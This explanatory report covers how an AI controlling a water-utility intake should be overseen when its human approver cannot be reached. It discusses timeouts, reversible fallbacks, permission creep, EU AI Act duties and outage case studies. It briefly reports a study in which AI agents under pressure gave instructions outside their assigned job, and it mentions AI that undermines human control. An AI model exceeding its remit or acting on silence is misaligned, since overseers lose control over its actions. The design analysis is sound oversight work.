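Withdrawal needs its own procedure, with a named person who may order it, prewritten wording, and the same channels and recipients as the original. A correction on Twitter reaches only some of the people who got the alert on their phones. At the intake, the recipients include the worker on the way to the river and the operators who have switched the town to the reservoir. Software should list everyone who received or acted on request 417 and keep sending them the withdrawal until each has acknowledged it.

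Making warnings as easy as possible to withdraw would also let an intruder or a faulty model cancel a genuine one. A two-stage message would reduce this risk. Any one person, or the AI itself, could immediately send "Request 417 is under review. Keep the intake closed." Only the manager or the acting deputy could send the all-clear. In Hawaiʻi, a message at 8:10 saying that officials had found no sign of a missile and were still checking would have spared people half an hour of the worst of their fear. They would still have stayed in shelter in case the alert was real.

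### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on providers, who develop AI systems, and on deployers, who use them in their work. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A European utility's intake AI would probably count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. They must enable the overseer to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

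Article 26 would require the utility, as the deployer, to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The utility would also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. That requirement gives a deputy or shift worker a legal basis to act, if the utility has trained them and given them real authority.

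Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 addresses an overseer who cannot be reached. Article 14 gives the overseer a stop button but has no rule for when its signal cannot get through. For some systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, it also requires two people to verify a match before anyone acts on it, but it does not provide for a substitute if one of them is unavailable. Under Article 26, a deployer that has a serious incident and cannot reach the provider takes on the reporting duties itself.

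A regulator could still infer a duty, because if people must be able to oversee a system effectively during use, a utility would struggle to defend running it for hours with nobody in contact. Article 15 also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust. Whether an hour without contact breaks Article 14 would depend on the system's autonomy and on what it did in that hour, and no court has yet decided such a case.

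The duties do not apply yet because amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as water supply, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices. A utility writing its specification now can include a rule for when the overseer cannot be reached, without waiting for a legal requirement.

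### How much authority to give away in advance

The case for wide delegation is that decisions may be urgent and an enemy or a storm may cut communications. According to an article in War on the Rocks, American forces are preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The article objects to talk of keeping a human "in the loop" because even existing conventional weapons lack continuous human oversight after launch. On this view, the human judgement that matters is the decision to authorise force before deployment. A rule that requires fresh approval would prevent forces from acting if the link were down at the critical moment.

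American targeting doctrine has moved the same way. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision that the military approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans currently initiate them, and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human remains in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

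The need for speed justifies advance permission only for actions that cannot wait, and those are usually few. At the intake, closing the valve is urgent, but reopening it can wait until somebody answers. A permission to "manage the intake" during an outage would be broader than speed justifies, because it would also cover reopening the valve.

When an approver is slow to respond, the request can go to a higher authority, so that it neither stalls nor goes ahead without approval. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo on defences against drones that tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment. If an authority has not answered a request within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary of War's office and cannot treat the silence as consent. The memo concerns approvals to field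 equipment and leaves the rules for using it unchanged, so a utility could adopt the principle but would need a deadline of minutes rather than days.

The main argument against wide delegation is that permissions grow. Suppose the AI may draw two hours' supply from the reservoir before a person has to approve more. Nothing goes wrong, so the staff raise the limit by 25% at each quarterly review. After seven reviews it stands at about 9.5 hours (2 × 1.25⁷), more than the nine hours the reservoir holds. Nobody would have agreed to that in one step. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a related distinction, drawn in earlier work, between an AI that actively undermines human control and people who passively stop exercising meaningful oversight. The staff would be doing the second, even though each increase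 was reasonable.

Renewing a permission should take some effort, because an expiry date does little to slow the widening of an AI's permissions if the manager can renew them all with one click. Each renewal should show the manager the original limit, the current limit, how often the AI used the permission, and how many of those uses a person later judged to be wrong. A permission that nobody renews should return to its original limit or end. If the AI has hardly ever used a permission, a long record without accidents is weak support for widening it.

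The other objection is that blame may be hard to assign. Annett and Giordano divide autonomy into five levels and expect responsibility to spread across a system's whole life cycle once it can select and carry out actions within a defined mission. At the highest level, they foresee cases where what happened can't be attributed to anyone. The engineer who set the threshold, the manager who signed the permission and the deputy who was asleep could each blame the others. Annett and Giordano recommend auditable logs of decisions and would allow more autonomy in urgent operations if safeguards are in place.

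Supporters of delegation can answer that a signed permission may make responsibility clearer than a hurried approval, because the manager has time to read it before signing and the log can record which permission the AI used, who signed it and when it was due to expire. This argument is convincing when the permission covers a single valve and one measured condition. It weakens as the permission gets broader, because a manager who signs "take all necessary measures to protect the water supply" cannot foresee what the AI will do.

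## What the system does while nobody answers

The water utility has authorized its intake AI to take one action, closing the valve, if nobody replies by the deadline. The utility could have chosen a different fallback. A system that gets no answer can hold its present state, stop, continue with its last instruction, revert to simpler automation or manual control, or take a limited action that somebody can undo later.

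| Fallback action | At the river intake | Where it works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Leave the valve open and keep asking | Proposals that can wait, such as a software update | The hazard grows during the wait |
| Stop | Shut down the whole plant | Machines that are harmless at rest | People depend on the output, or the stopped machine is in the way |
| Continue on the last instruction | Keep drawing the share of river water that the manager last ordered | Short interruptions and half-finished actions | The instruction goes out of date |
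| Revert | Let a simple relay close the valve at a fixed oil level, or have the shift worker run the intake | Failures of the AI itself | The simpler method misses more, or the worker is out of practice |
| Limited reversible action | Close the intake and draw on the reservoir | Cases where acting early is cheap to undo | The reserve runs out |

The choice between holding and closing depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose a needless closure does 2,000 units of harm and contaminated water in the plant does 5,000, in any unit the utility chooses. Closing is then the better fallback whenever the probability of contamination is above 2,000/7,000, or about 29%. In request 417, the AI estimated this probability at 55–80%.

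Closing the valve is a safe fallback only while the reservoir lasts. The reservoir holds nine hours of supply and the valve takes forty minutes to reopen, so somebody has to decide within 8 hours 20 minutes, or sooner if a neighbouring town draws on the same reservoir. The fallback therefore needs a second stage, such as asking customers to save water when four hours remain. It also can't depend on whatever has failed. If the command that starts the reservoir pumps travels over the same mobile network as the manager's messages, a storm that cuts off the manager can also disable the fallback.

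### Wuhan: stopping in traffic

Stopping is usually the cautious choice for a driverless car at the kerb or in a depot, but not always in the middle of a road. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) puts the first calls to the police at 8:57 p.m. Traffic and transport officials went to the scene with Apollo Go staff, and the police reported no injuries.

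The police's preliminary finding was a "system malfunction", and they did not say how many cars had stopped, according to an AFP report in The Star's *Wuhan police*. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, cites media reports of at least 100 cars, and AFP put the local fleet at more than 500. One car played an automated voice message citing a "network issue". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central systems than suffered a fault in their driving software. This is expert opinion, and no investigation has been published, but it is compatible with the police finding because a lost connection could also count as a system malfunction.

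Whether stopping on the spot was the right fallback depends on the cause. If the cars had lost only their connection, they could still detect their surroundings and steer, so they should have driven to the roadside or the next exit. If the driving software had failed, stopping may have been all they could do.

Lu Guanggu was a passenger in a car that halted on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because of the heavy traffic. He called customer service repeatedly and got no answer, while the app still showed his trip as active. The voice message came after about 30 minutes. The car left the main carriageway only after its SOS system responded. His 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. The car was able to pull over, which favours Zhu's theory, although Baidu may have repaired something by then.

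Other passengers posted videos of unanswered calls from the tablets in their cars, and some videos showed stationary robotaxis being hit from behind. The calls may have failed because the network was down or because too many people were calling. Either way, the escalation path failed at the same time as the cars. Traffic can handle one stopped car, but a whole fleet stopping becomes a public problem, as it did in the San Francisco blackout.

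If the vehicle can still drive, a better fallback would be to leave the road at the next exit, or to stop on the hard shoulder if it can't, and to stop in a traffic lane only if neither is possible. The vehicle has to store the map and the rules on board, because it cannot download them after the link has failed.

The stoppage affected Baidu's competitors too. In April China suspended new licences for cars that can drive themselves in most conditions without a human. Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026) reported that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology was among the agencies involved, and that local governments had to tighten their safety reviews. Companies could not add vehicles, begin new tests or expand to more cities during the suspension, according to Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*.

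### Lost links in the air and in space

A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air, so its designers cannot rely on stopping it. Procedures for large drones vary, but a typical one has five steps.

1. The drone notices that signals from its ground station have ceased, and waits a set time in case they resume.
2. It changes its transponder code to 7400, which tells air traffic controllers that it has lost its link.
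3. It follows a route loaded before take-off, often climbing first to improve reception.
4. It circles at a planned point while it tries to reconnect.
5. If the link has not returned by a set time or fuel level, it flies to a landing site. If it cannot reach one, it comes down in an area chosen because few people are there.

Meanwhile the remote pilot phones the controllers, who can clear other aircraft from the route because they know what the drone will do next. The intake's fallback needs to be just as predictable. If the reservoir operators know the valve will close at 02:20, they can have their pumps ready.

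Small drones that lose their control link usually hover, climb to a preset height, fly back to where they took off and land. This can go wrong if they took off from a boat that has since moved. More elaborate procedures can fail too. In August 2010 a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link in Maryland, and a software fault kept it from following its return procedure. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control.

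Spacecraft rely on a command-loss timer, which works over days or weeks.

1. Every valid command from Earth resets a countdown.
2. If the countdown reaches zero, the software assumes that the spacecraft's own equipment may be at fault.
3. It switches to a backup receiver or a different antenna, and may turn the spacecraft to point at Earth.
4. It listens for a set period.
5. If no command arrives, it tries the next combination of equipment, and continues until one works.

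The two procedures differ because drones and spacecraft face different dangers. A drone has limited fuel and shares the sky with other aircraft, so it begins to act within seconds or minutes and aims to end the flight safely. A distant spacecraft is unlikely to hit anything and has nowhere to land, so it should try to restore contact. The intake needs both responses. Closing the valve makes the plant safe for a while, and switching to a second modem may let the manager take over again.

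Voyager 2 showed both the value and the risk of such a timer in April 1978. Controllers had sent it no commands for a week, so the timer ran out and the spacecraft switched from a healthy main receiver to its backup. The backup turned out to have a fault that kept it from following changes in the signal's frequency. Twelve hours later the software switched back to the main receiver, which soon failed for good. Controllers then had to wait another week for the timer to select the backup again. They worked around its fault by calculating the exact frequency to transmit on.

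The first switch was a false alarm, because the receiver was working and the people on Earth had not sent anything. But the same timer saved the mission a week later, when the main receiver had failed and the spacecraft could not have received a command to switch. The false alarm was tolerable because the software could undo the switch.

### Asking, buying time and acting

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) presents a general theory of transfer-of-control strategies, which it defines as sequences planned in advance from two kinds of action. One passes the decision to a person or a machine, and the other changes the arrangements with everyone else to buy time. In the paper's notation, H(5)A means asking the human, waiting up to five minutes, and then letting the software agent decide. D stands for buying time, so HDA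 means asking the human, postponing the event, and then letting the agent decide.

The idea grew out of failures in the researchers' own office. In a project called Electric Elves, each researcher had a software assistant, Friday, that rescheduled meetings and handled other chores. In an early version, a Friday that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which Friday acted by itself. One Friday then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else.

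Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation of each strategy's expected value. It includes how good each party's decision is likely to be, when a reply is likely to come, the harm done by delay, and the disadvantages of arranging more time. They estimated that users took an average of five minutes to reply at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days when asked to give a presentation, so no single time limit could suit all three. The calculation also explained the earlier failures. Waiting five minutes and then acting works well if the software decides about as well as the user, but very badly if the user's decision is worth ten times as much as the software's.

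Extra time turned out to be most valuable when the chance of a reply is moderate, because it brings no answer when the chance is very low and is unnecessary when the chance is very high. The calculation also accounts for later decisions, so the system can choose one long postponement over 50 short ones. Users could add fixed rules forbidding particular actions, whatever their expected value. The researchers report that the new version ran for months and made consistently sensible choices, though they were assessing their own system and were among its users. Scerri, Sycara and Tambe later applied such strategies to many drones and a few people in *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (2004).

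At the intake, the limited reversible action also gives the manager more time to answer. The AI asks whether to close the valve and closes it if nobody answers. It then asks whether to reopen the valve, a decision that can wait hours instead of minutes and that the AI never has to make by itself.

### How long to wait

One result in Scerri and colleagues' article seems to count against timeouts. If a reply is equally likely to arrive in every minute and the harm from delay does not accelerate, an agent that was right to ask should wait indefinitely, because the outlook after ten minutes without a reply is as good as it was at the start.

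At the intake, however, the outlook gets worse, because silence is evidence that the link is down. A timeout can be derived from that. Four quantities are needed:

- *r* is the rate at which replies arrive if the link works. The manager takes two minutes on average, so *r* = 0.5 per minute.
- *G* is the average gain from a human decision over the fallback, here 100.
- *h* is the cost of a minute's delay, here 10.
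- *p*(*t*) is the probability that the link works after *t* minutes of silence.

Waiting a little longer, for a time Δ*t*, costs *h*Δ*t*. It brings a reply with probability *p*(*t*) × *r* × Δ*t*, and the reply is worth *G*. Waiting is therefore worthwhile while

*p*(*t*) × *r* × *G* > *h*.

With these figures, *r* × *G* is 50 a minute, so the software should wait while the probability that the link works is above 10/50, or 20%.

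#### What silence reveals

Imagine 1,000 requests sent when the software is 90% confident in the link. About 900 go out over a working link and 100 over a dead one. After four minutes, 13.5% of the 900 (e^(−0.5×4)), or about 122, are still unanswered, along with all 100 on the dead link. Of the 222 requests that remain, 122 have a working link, so confidence has fallen to 55%. In general, Bayes' rule gives

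*p*(*t*) = *p*₀e^(−*rt*) / (*p*₀e^(−*rt*) + 1 − *p*₀),

where *p*₀ is the confidence at the start.

The arithmetic is easier with odds. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the link works, and the 20% threshold means odds of 1 to 4. The odds have to fall by a factor of 36, and silence multiplies them by e^(−0.5*t*), so the wait is ln(36)/0.5, or about 7.2 minutes. Starting from 50%, the odds only have to fall from 1 to 1 to 1 to 4, which takes ln(4)/0.5, or about 2.8 minutes. The general formula is

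*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × (*rG* − *h*)/*h* ].

In a storm, when the intake's link is down 30% of the time, the starting confidence is 70% and the wait is about 4.5 minutes. If the starting confidence is 20% or less, the software should take the fallback at once.

The next table compares the best wait with the fixed ten minutes that request 417 allowed. The values show how much better each plan is, on average, than taking the fallback immediately.

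| Starting confidence in the link | Best wait | Value of the best wait | Value of waiting up to 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.2 min | 63 | 62 |
| 70% | 4.5 min | 37 | 26 |
| 50% | 2.8 min | 16 | −10 |

When the link is doubtful, waiting ten minutes for an answer is worse than not waiting at all, though a timeout that is a few minutes too long hardly matters on a good link.

#### What the formula assumes

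*G* is the easiest number to get wrong. The manager in the earlier example had time to check and, out of 100 requests, refused 15 needless closures and 4 necessary ones. With the costs given above, *G* is 0.15 × 2,000 − 0.04 × 5,000, or 100. But if contaminated water cost 8,000 instead of 5,000, *G* would be −20. In that case, the utility should close the intake at once and ask the manager afterwards whether to reopen it.

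The formula also assumes that a reply is equally likely in every minute. A manager who spends four minutes checking the charts will be silent for that long even on a perfect link, so early silence reveals less about the link than the formula implies, and the system should wait longer. "The link works" must also mean that the whole path works, including that the manager is awake, so a delivery receipt alone is not enough to establish it.

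The formula assumes that the link stays up or down throughout the wait. If the link is intermittent, a longer wait may be worthwhile. The formula also assumes that each minute of delay does the same harm, although the harm jumps when the contaminated water arrives. Under the earlier time budget, the closure has to begin within six minutes of the request, even if the formula gives 7.2 minutes.

#### Why an irreversible action needs a different rule

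This calculation should not trigger an action that nobody can undo. The timer measures doubt about the link, and silence is not evidence for or against the proposed action. When the timer runs out, there is still a 20% chance that the link works and the manager is about to answer. If the manager refuses late, a closed valve can be reopened in forty minutes, but a missile launch can't be reversed.

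Entering a very large value for *G* doesn't help much either. The wait grows only with the logarithm of the stakes, so raising *G* from 100 to 1,000,000 lengthens it from 7.2 minutes to 26. The wait is this short because the formula treats a dead link as permanent. In practice somebody will probably repair the link, and the manager can then correct a mistake, but only if the action was reversible.

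Acting on silence also creates a security problem, because anyone who can jam the link can trigger the action. Closing the intake this way would be a nuisance, but an attacker who could make the software destroy equipment or delete its only backup could do serious damage. The software should therefore wait for explicit approval before doing anything irreversible, and the designer should look for a reversible step that makes the wait safer.

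### When an AI agent gets no reply

Software agents face the same choice between waiting and acting. Tallam, whose architecture requires positive permission for each action, defines six ways to interrupt an agent. "Escalate" suspends the agent's work until a person, a more senior agent or another workflow responds, and its definition includes no time limit. Two of the other interruptions can have one. "Defer" waits for a condition until a deadline, after which the system re-evaluates the case. "Pause" has an optional timeout, after which the agent resumes from where it stopped, subject to later checks. A designer who uses "pause" to wait for approval should confirm that those checks would catch an unapproved action.

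*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* proposes that the system follow a safe default, set by policy, when an approval deadline passes. It treats an unavailable human as a type of failure that needs a planned response, which can be a substitute approver, a safe fallback or termination. It states that software must not treat a lost connection to the controlling service as permission to act without control.

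Suspension suits an agent that is about to delete a database, and a deadline suits the intake. Many tasks fall between these two. Suppose an agent is changing the settings on ten servers and stops to ask for approval after the fifth. Until somebody answers, half the servers run on the old settings and half on the new, which may be worse than having all ten on either. A safe default would restore the first five to their old settings.

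That works only if the agent's earlier steps are reversible. Tallam's design sorts actions by whether the system can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for those it can't compensate for, such as sending an email. An agent that follows this rule would get approval for an irreversible step before starting the task, while it can still reach people.

Neither proposal establishes which default is safe for a given task or shows how well it works in practice when no human answers. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* has no large-scale evaluation, and Tallam's tests cover the core of the policy engine, not live agents.

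#### Agents under growing difficulty

An agent's dependence on people can increase just as those people become harder to reach. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, September 2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each worked through 12 health-care tasks five times, for a total of 120 simulated runs. The tasks came from interviews and design work with health-care staff and other stakeholders, and included registering emergency patients and monitoring people overnight in a sleep clinic.

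Each run had a light, a medium and a heavy stage. At each stage, the agent learned of a new technical problem, a development with the patient, and an operational difficulty, such as a staff shortage or a queue. Earlier problems stayed unresolved. The agent then wrote a plan and an assessment of the situation. The table shows how many of the 120 plans contained each feature.

| Feature of the plan | Light stage | Heavy stage |
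|---|---|---|
| Tries another way to complete the original task | 104 | 31 |
| Changes, suspends or postpones the task | 5 | 115 |
| Seeks human support | 10 | 120 |
| Cannot complete the core task without a human | 0 | 88 |
| Makes a concrete request to an identifiable role or team | 5 | 62 |
| States a limit on the agent's own abilities | 8 | 34 |

By the medium stage, 111 of the 120 plans already included seeking human support. Asking for help in a worsening situation is sensible, but at the heavy stage 58 plans included this step without a concrete request to an identifiable role or team. In a busy emergency department, such a request could easily go unanswered because nobody knows they are responsible for it. Software could block a request until the agent has filled in a recipient, a task and a deadline.

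At the heavy stage, 49 plans also included specialised instructions or interventions outside the agent's nominal job. In one medium-stage run, an agent responsible for registration told an injured patient to keep firm pressure on a bandage. That is reasonable first aid, but the researchers deliberately recorded only that such behaviour occurred, not whether it was appropriate. A designer has to make that judgement in advance. An agent that may give basic first-aid advice when no nurse answers needs a list of what it may say, because it might otherwise improvise riskier advice.

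The experiment has important limits. The agents only wrote plans, and each new difficulty was scripted regardless of what they proposed. The study therefore shows how requests for help change under pressure, but not what an agent with real tools would do after its request went unanswered. One researcher coded the responses, consulting two other AI models about difficult cases, and a second reviewed the results.

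### Returning to operation without AI

If the AI itself is the problem, the remaining option is to run the plant without it. CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on this on 3 December 2025. They tell operators of critical infrastructure to set thresholds for defaulting to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs are no longer accurate or safe enough. Operators should also build failsafes that let the AI "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations". Their existing safety and emergency procedures should cover the new ways an AI can fail and explain how to bypass or replace it.

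The agencies' voluntary guidance also advises limiting an AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

The passages on thresholds and failsafes leave the details to each operator. They give no figure for when to switch, no limit on how long to wait for a reply, and no rule for choosing a safe state when the responsible person can't be reached. That is understandable because the document covers dams, wastewater plants and traffic systems, which each have their own safe states. But a utility could follow the advice and still be unprepared for when the AI's outputs are good and nobody answers. A threshold based on output quality would not trigger in that case, so the utility needs a second one based on lost contact.

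The guidance also warns that people who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand. Even a skilled worker may be too slow. Suppose the shift worker at the intake needs 15 minutes to walk round and read every sensor. A spill that passes the upstream sensor just after a reading will reach the intake in 12 minutes, before the next reading. The utility could add a simple relay that closes the valve at half the usual oil limit whenever the AI is off. It would cause more needless closures, but it would work without a network, a model or anyone to answer a message.

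## Restoring contact, and writing and testing the specification

Suppose the network stored the manager's refusal of request 417 instead of losing it, and the link to the river intake was down from 02:16 until 05:40. The software closed the valve at 02:20, as planned. When contact returns, the refusal arrives more than three hours late and looks like a new order to reopen the intake. An order to release 500 cubic metres from the reservoir arrives twice, because the manager's phone sent it again when no confirmation came. About 200 queued alerts reach the phone within seconds, while the manager still believes the intake is open.

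### Old orders, repeated orders and the backlog

The software should first discard expired messages. Request 417 expired at 02:40, so the refusal no longer counts. The software logs the refusal and tells the manager that it came too late. This check needs a correct clock, and a controller that restarts after a power cut may revert to an old date and accept expired messages. The controller should refuse remote orders until it has set its clock.

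Email providers treat old messages differently, as Microsoft's outage of November 2026 showed. A software defect left more than 80% of the servers at one of its network gateways unresponsive. Most affected users could not open their mailboxes for almost 24 hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, and Anthropic said that its mail and calendar tools for Microsoft 365 returned errors for many requests. People on other services could still send email to the affected accounts. According to Jacobson's *What to know about Microsoft's outage* (2026), the senders' providers accepted the messages, held them and kept trying to deliver them, so the senders saw no immediate error.

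Microsoft normally stops trying to deliver a message after 24 hours, but it raised the limit to 48. All the queued business mail arrived, according to Clubic's *Après la panne d’Outlook Microsoft confirme que certains e-mails ne sont jamais*. Some messages to personal accounts that had been idle for over 30 days still expired, and their senders received a notice. In its final report, Microsoft first states that no email was lost, then acknowledges this exception a few pages later.

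A longer limit works for a letter, which is usually still worth reading two days later, but not for an approval. A utility that sends approval requests by email therefore needs its own software to check the expiry time in each message.

The next step is to make repeated orders harmless. Closing a valve twice has the same effect as closing it once, which engineers call idempotence, but releasing 500 cubic metres twice drains 1,000. If each order has a number, the software can detect a second copy and reply with the result of the first. The phone has to reuse the number when it resends, because a new number would make it a new order. The controller also has to save the number before it opens the reservoir, so that if it crashes halfway, it will find the unfinished order when it restarts and can check the flow meter before releasing more water.

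People need the same protection against repeating an action already taken. PCQuest's *Microsoft 365 is back online but Outlook emails are still playing catch-up* (2026) warned businesses that rerunning automated workflows without checking their earlier status could create duplicate requests. Hospital doctors and nurses interviewed for *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* said that when the system was down, they were unsure whether a patient asking for pain relief had recently had a dose.

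The backlog comes third. If the manager can deal with three alerts a minute and one new alert arrives every minute, clearing 200 takes 200 / (3 − 1), or 100 minutes. If 180 of them have expired or repeat one another, the remaining 20 take ten minutes. Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage* reported a similar problem at Microsoft, where waiting traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they returned, and they failed again. Engineers eventually repaired the servers in groups and let the traffic back gradually.

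Before any of the 20 alerts, the manager should get a summary:

> 05:40: The intake has been CLOSED since 02:20. Your refusal of 417 came too late. Oil has been normal since 04:35. The reservoir has 5h40 left, and a decision on reopening is due by 10:40. The deputy is in charge. Twenty alerts follow.

The summary names the deputy because the manager regains authority only after a briefing, as in any transfer of command, and not simply by reconnecting. Until the briefing is done, an order from the manager's phone should not move the valve.

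### Checking what happened during the gap

The last step is to compare what the software logged with what people did. Hospitals have long done this, because their staff switch to paper when electronic records fail.

Copying introduces errors. After an unplanned outage in critical care at King's College Hospital in London, pharmacists and doctors compared the paper drug charts of 47 patients with the electronic prescriptions. They found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy, according to their summary in *39th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2019). Pharmacists had double-checked the paper charts during the outage, but not consistently. Electronic prescribing produces errors too, so the outage may not account for all 26.

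Records passed between organisations cause further trouble. In one incident in *Continuity of Operations in Newborn Screening*, a Florida laboratory took over the testing of newborns from Tennessee. Florida's software would not accept Tennessee's specimen numbers, and staff had to type patients' details from poor photocopies of handwritten forms. The laboratories were still correcting typing errors several months later. They have since decided to send only original forms.

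Computer Weekly reported that the London hospital trust Guy's and St Thomas' lost both its data centres, which were meant to back each other up, in the heatwave of 19 July 2022. Staff switched to paper. In BBC News' *Hospital in meltdown over IT issues* (2022), a doctor described misspelt names that kept scans from showing up and stacks of test results that included those of patients on other wards. The trust's review identified one case of moderate harm and 20 of low harm, according to Patient Safety Learning.

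Some hospitals have planned how they will return to normal. *A practical cyberattack contingency plan for radiation oncology* describes a separate computer that copies patients' treatment records every hour during the day and then disconnects from the network. If an attack disables the main system, staff treat patients with a second one, then transfer the new records to the main system once it has been rebuilt. The hospital in *Beirut Port Blast* had no such plan for its emergency department's electronic dashboard. After the influx of casualties from the 2020 explosion, it had to assemble a group of clinicians and IT staff to clean up the data.

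At the intake, each line of the shift worker's paper log needs a clock time, a reading, an action and a request number. The next day, the worker and the manager compare it with the software's log. If the logs differ on whether the valve was open, they check the flow meter. When they type in the paper readings, they must enter the time the worker took each one. Otherwise the AI could treat last night's river readings as this morning's.

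### The specification on one page

Putting the earlier rules for the intake on one page shows that they conflict. The AI may close the valve by itself only if two sensors read above the limit. But the second near-bank sensor is at the intake, so the oil has already arrived by the time that sensor confirms an upstream reading. The utility therefore installs a second oil probe beside the upstream one.

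The wait also has to leave time for the four-minute closure before the oil arrives at minute 12. The earlier calculation gave a wait of about seven minutes on a good link and three on a doubtful one. Seven minutes is too long if the software sends the request only after the AI confirms the reading. If the software sends the request at the first high reading and withdraws it when the reading doesn't last, the closure ends at minute 11, even with the seven-minute wait.

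| Entry | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The AI suspects contamination, or either upstream probe exceeds the oil limit. The software withdraws the request if the high reading lasts less than two minutes. | A fixed limit catches some of the errors that the AI makes with high confidence. |
| Message fields | Observation with clock time, proposed action, confidence range and basis, reply deadline, consequence of silence, expiry, number and code, all in one text. | The message has to make sense by itself on a narrow link or after a delay. |
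| Channels in order | Phone app, landline, satellite messenger. Closure requests use all three at once. Other messages move on after 1 minute on the app and 2 on the landline. | Trying the channels in turn could use up three of the seven minutes. |
| Heartbeat | Every 10 seconds, with the age of the oldest reading. The console shows lost contact after 3 misses and pages the manager and a technician after 7. Every 5 minutes, the model has to recognise a stored contamination. | Most short interruptions need no one's help. A running server can hide a failed model. |
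| People and timeouts | Good link (receipts for at least 80% of the last 20 test messages): manager at once, deputy at minute 2, fallback at minute 7. Doubtful link: both at once, fallback at minute 3. | The deputy needs three minutes for a full check. On a doubtful link, a longer wait rarely brings a reply. |
| Authority | The manager decides, or the deputy if the manager has not accepted. After 5 minutes without contact, the shift worker may close the intake but not reopen it. The software may close it once; this permission ends on 31 March. | Closing is urgent and reversible. Reopening can wait for whoever holds the manager's role. |
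| Fallback action | If both upstream probes are above the limit, close the intake and draw on the reservoir. Otherwise leave it open and keep asking. Ask customers to save water when four hours' supply remains. | The utility can undo a needless closure in forty minutes, but oil could stop the plant for days. The reservoir lasts only nine hours. |
| Return to normal | Discard expired messages, ignore repeats, send a summary that names who is in charge, then send the remaining alerts, urgent ones first. Reopen only after a new reading and an order from the person in charge. | An old order must not move the valve, and the manager needs the main facts before the details. |
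| Records | For each request, log when the software sent it and when someone received, accepted and decided it, the state of the link, who was in charge and which permission applied. Keep a copy and paper forms at the plant. | The utility needs these to measure the path and to establish who was responsible. |

Three minutes is too short for the manager's full check, so when the link is doubtful, the intake should stay open only if the manager refuses to close it and gives a definite reason, such as that a technician is calibrating both probes.

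The records entry includes the permission because a complete list of actions may not show who authorised them. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* points out that even when ordinary software logs record every call an agent makes, an investigator may be unable to tell which actions fell under a particular delegation.

### What large exercises do and find

A specification that looks complete can fail because of a wrong phone number, and utilities find such faults through exercises. The North American power industry's largest exercise is GridEx, which NERC has organised every two years since 2011. Over two days, planners send utilities and government agencies a scripted series of simulated cyber and physical attacks, such as a report of a damaged substation. Staff respond using their own organisation's procedures, without touching the live grid. In a separate discussion, executives work through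 decisions that affect the whole industry. About 6,500 people from 450 organisations took part in 2017.

NERC's reports have recommended stronger backup communications and closer coordination with telecoms companies. But the public reports mostly contain participant counts and lessons learned, so an outsider can't tell from them whether utilities now reach the right person faster.

Google goes further and disables real systems. It has held company-wide disaster tests, called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), every year since 2006. In 2012, Kripa Krishnan, who ran the programme, described scenarios in which staff elsewhere had to manage without the company's Californian headquarters. In another scenario, a data centre on backup power had to buy more diesel, and staff were unsure how to get emergency spending approved, a problem that testing only the generators would have missed. Google's engineers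 can stop a test if it begins to harm users, and a water utility would need the same option.

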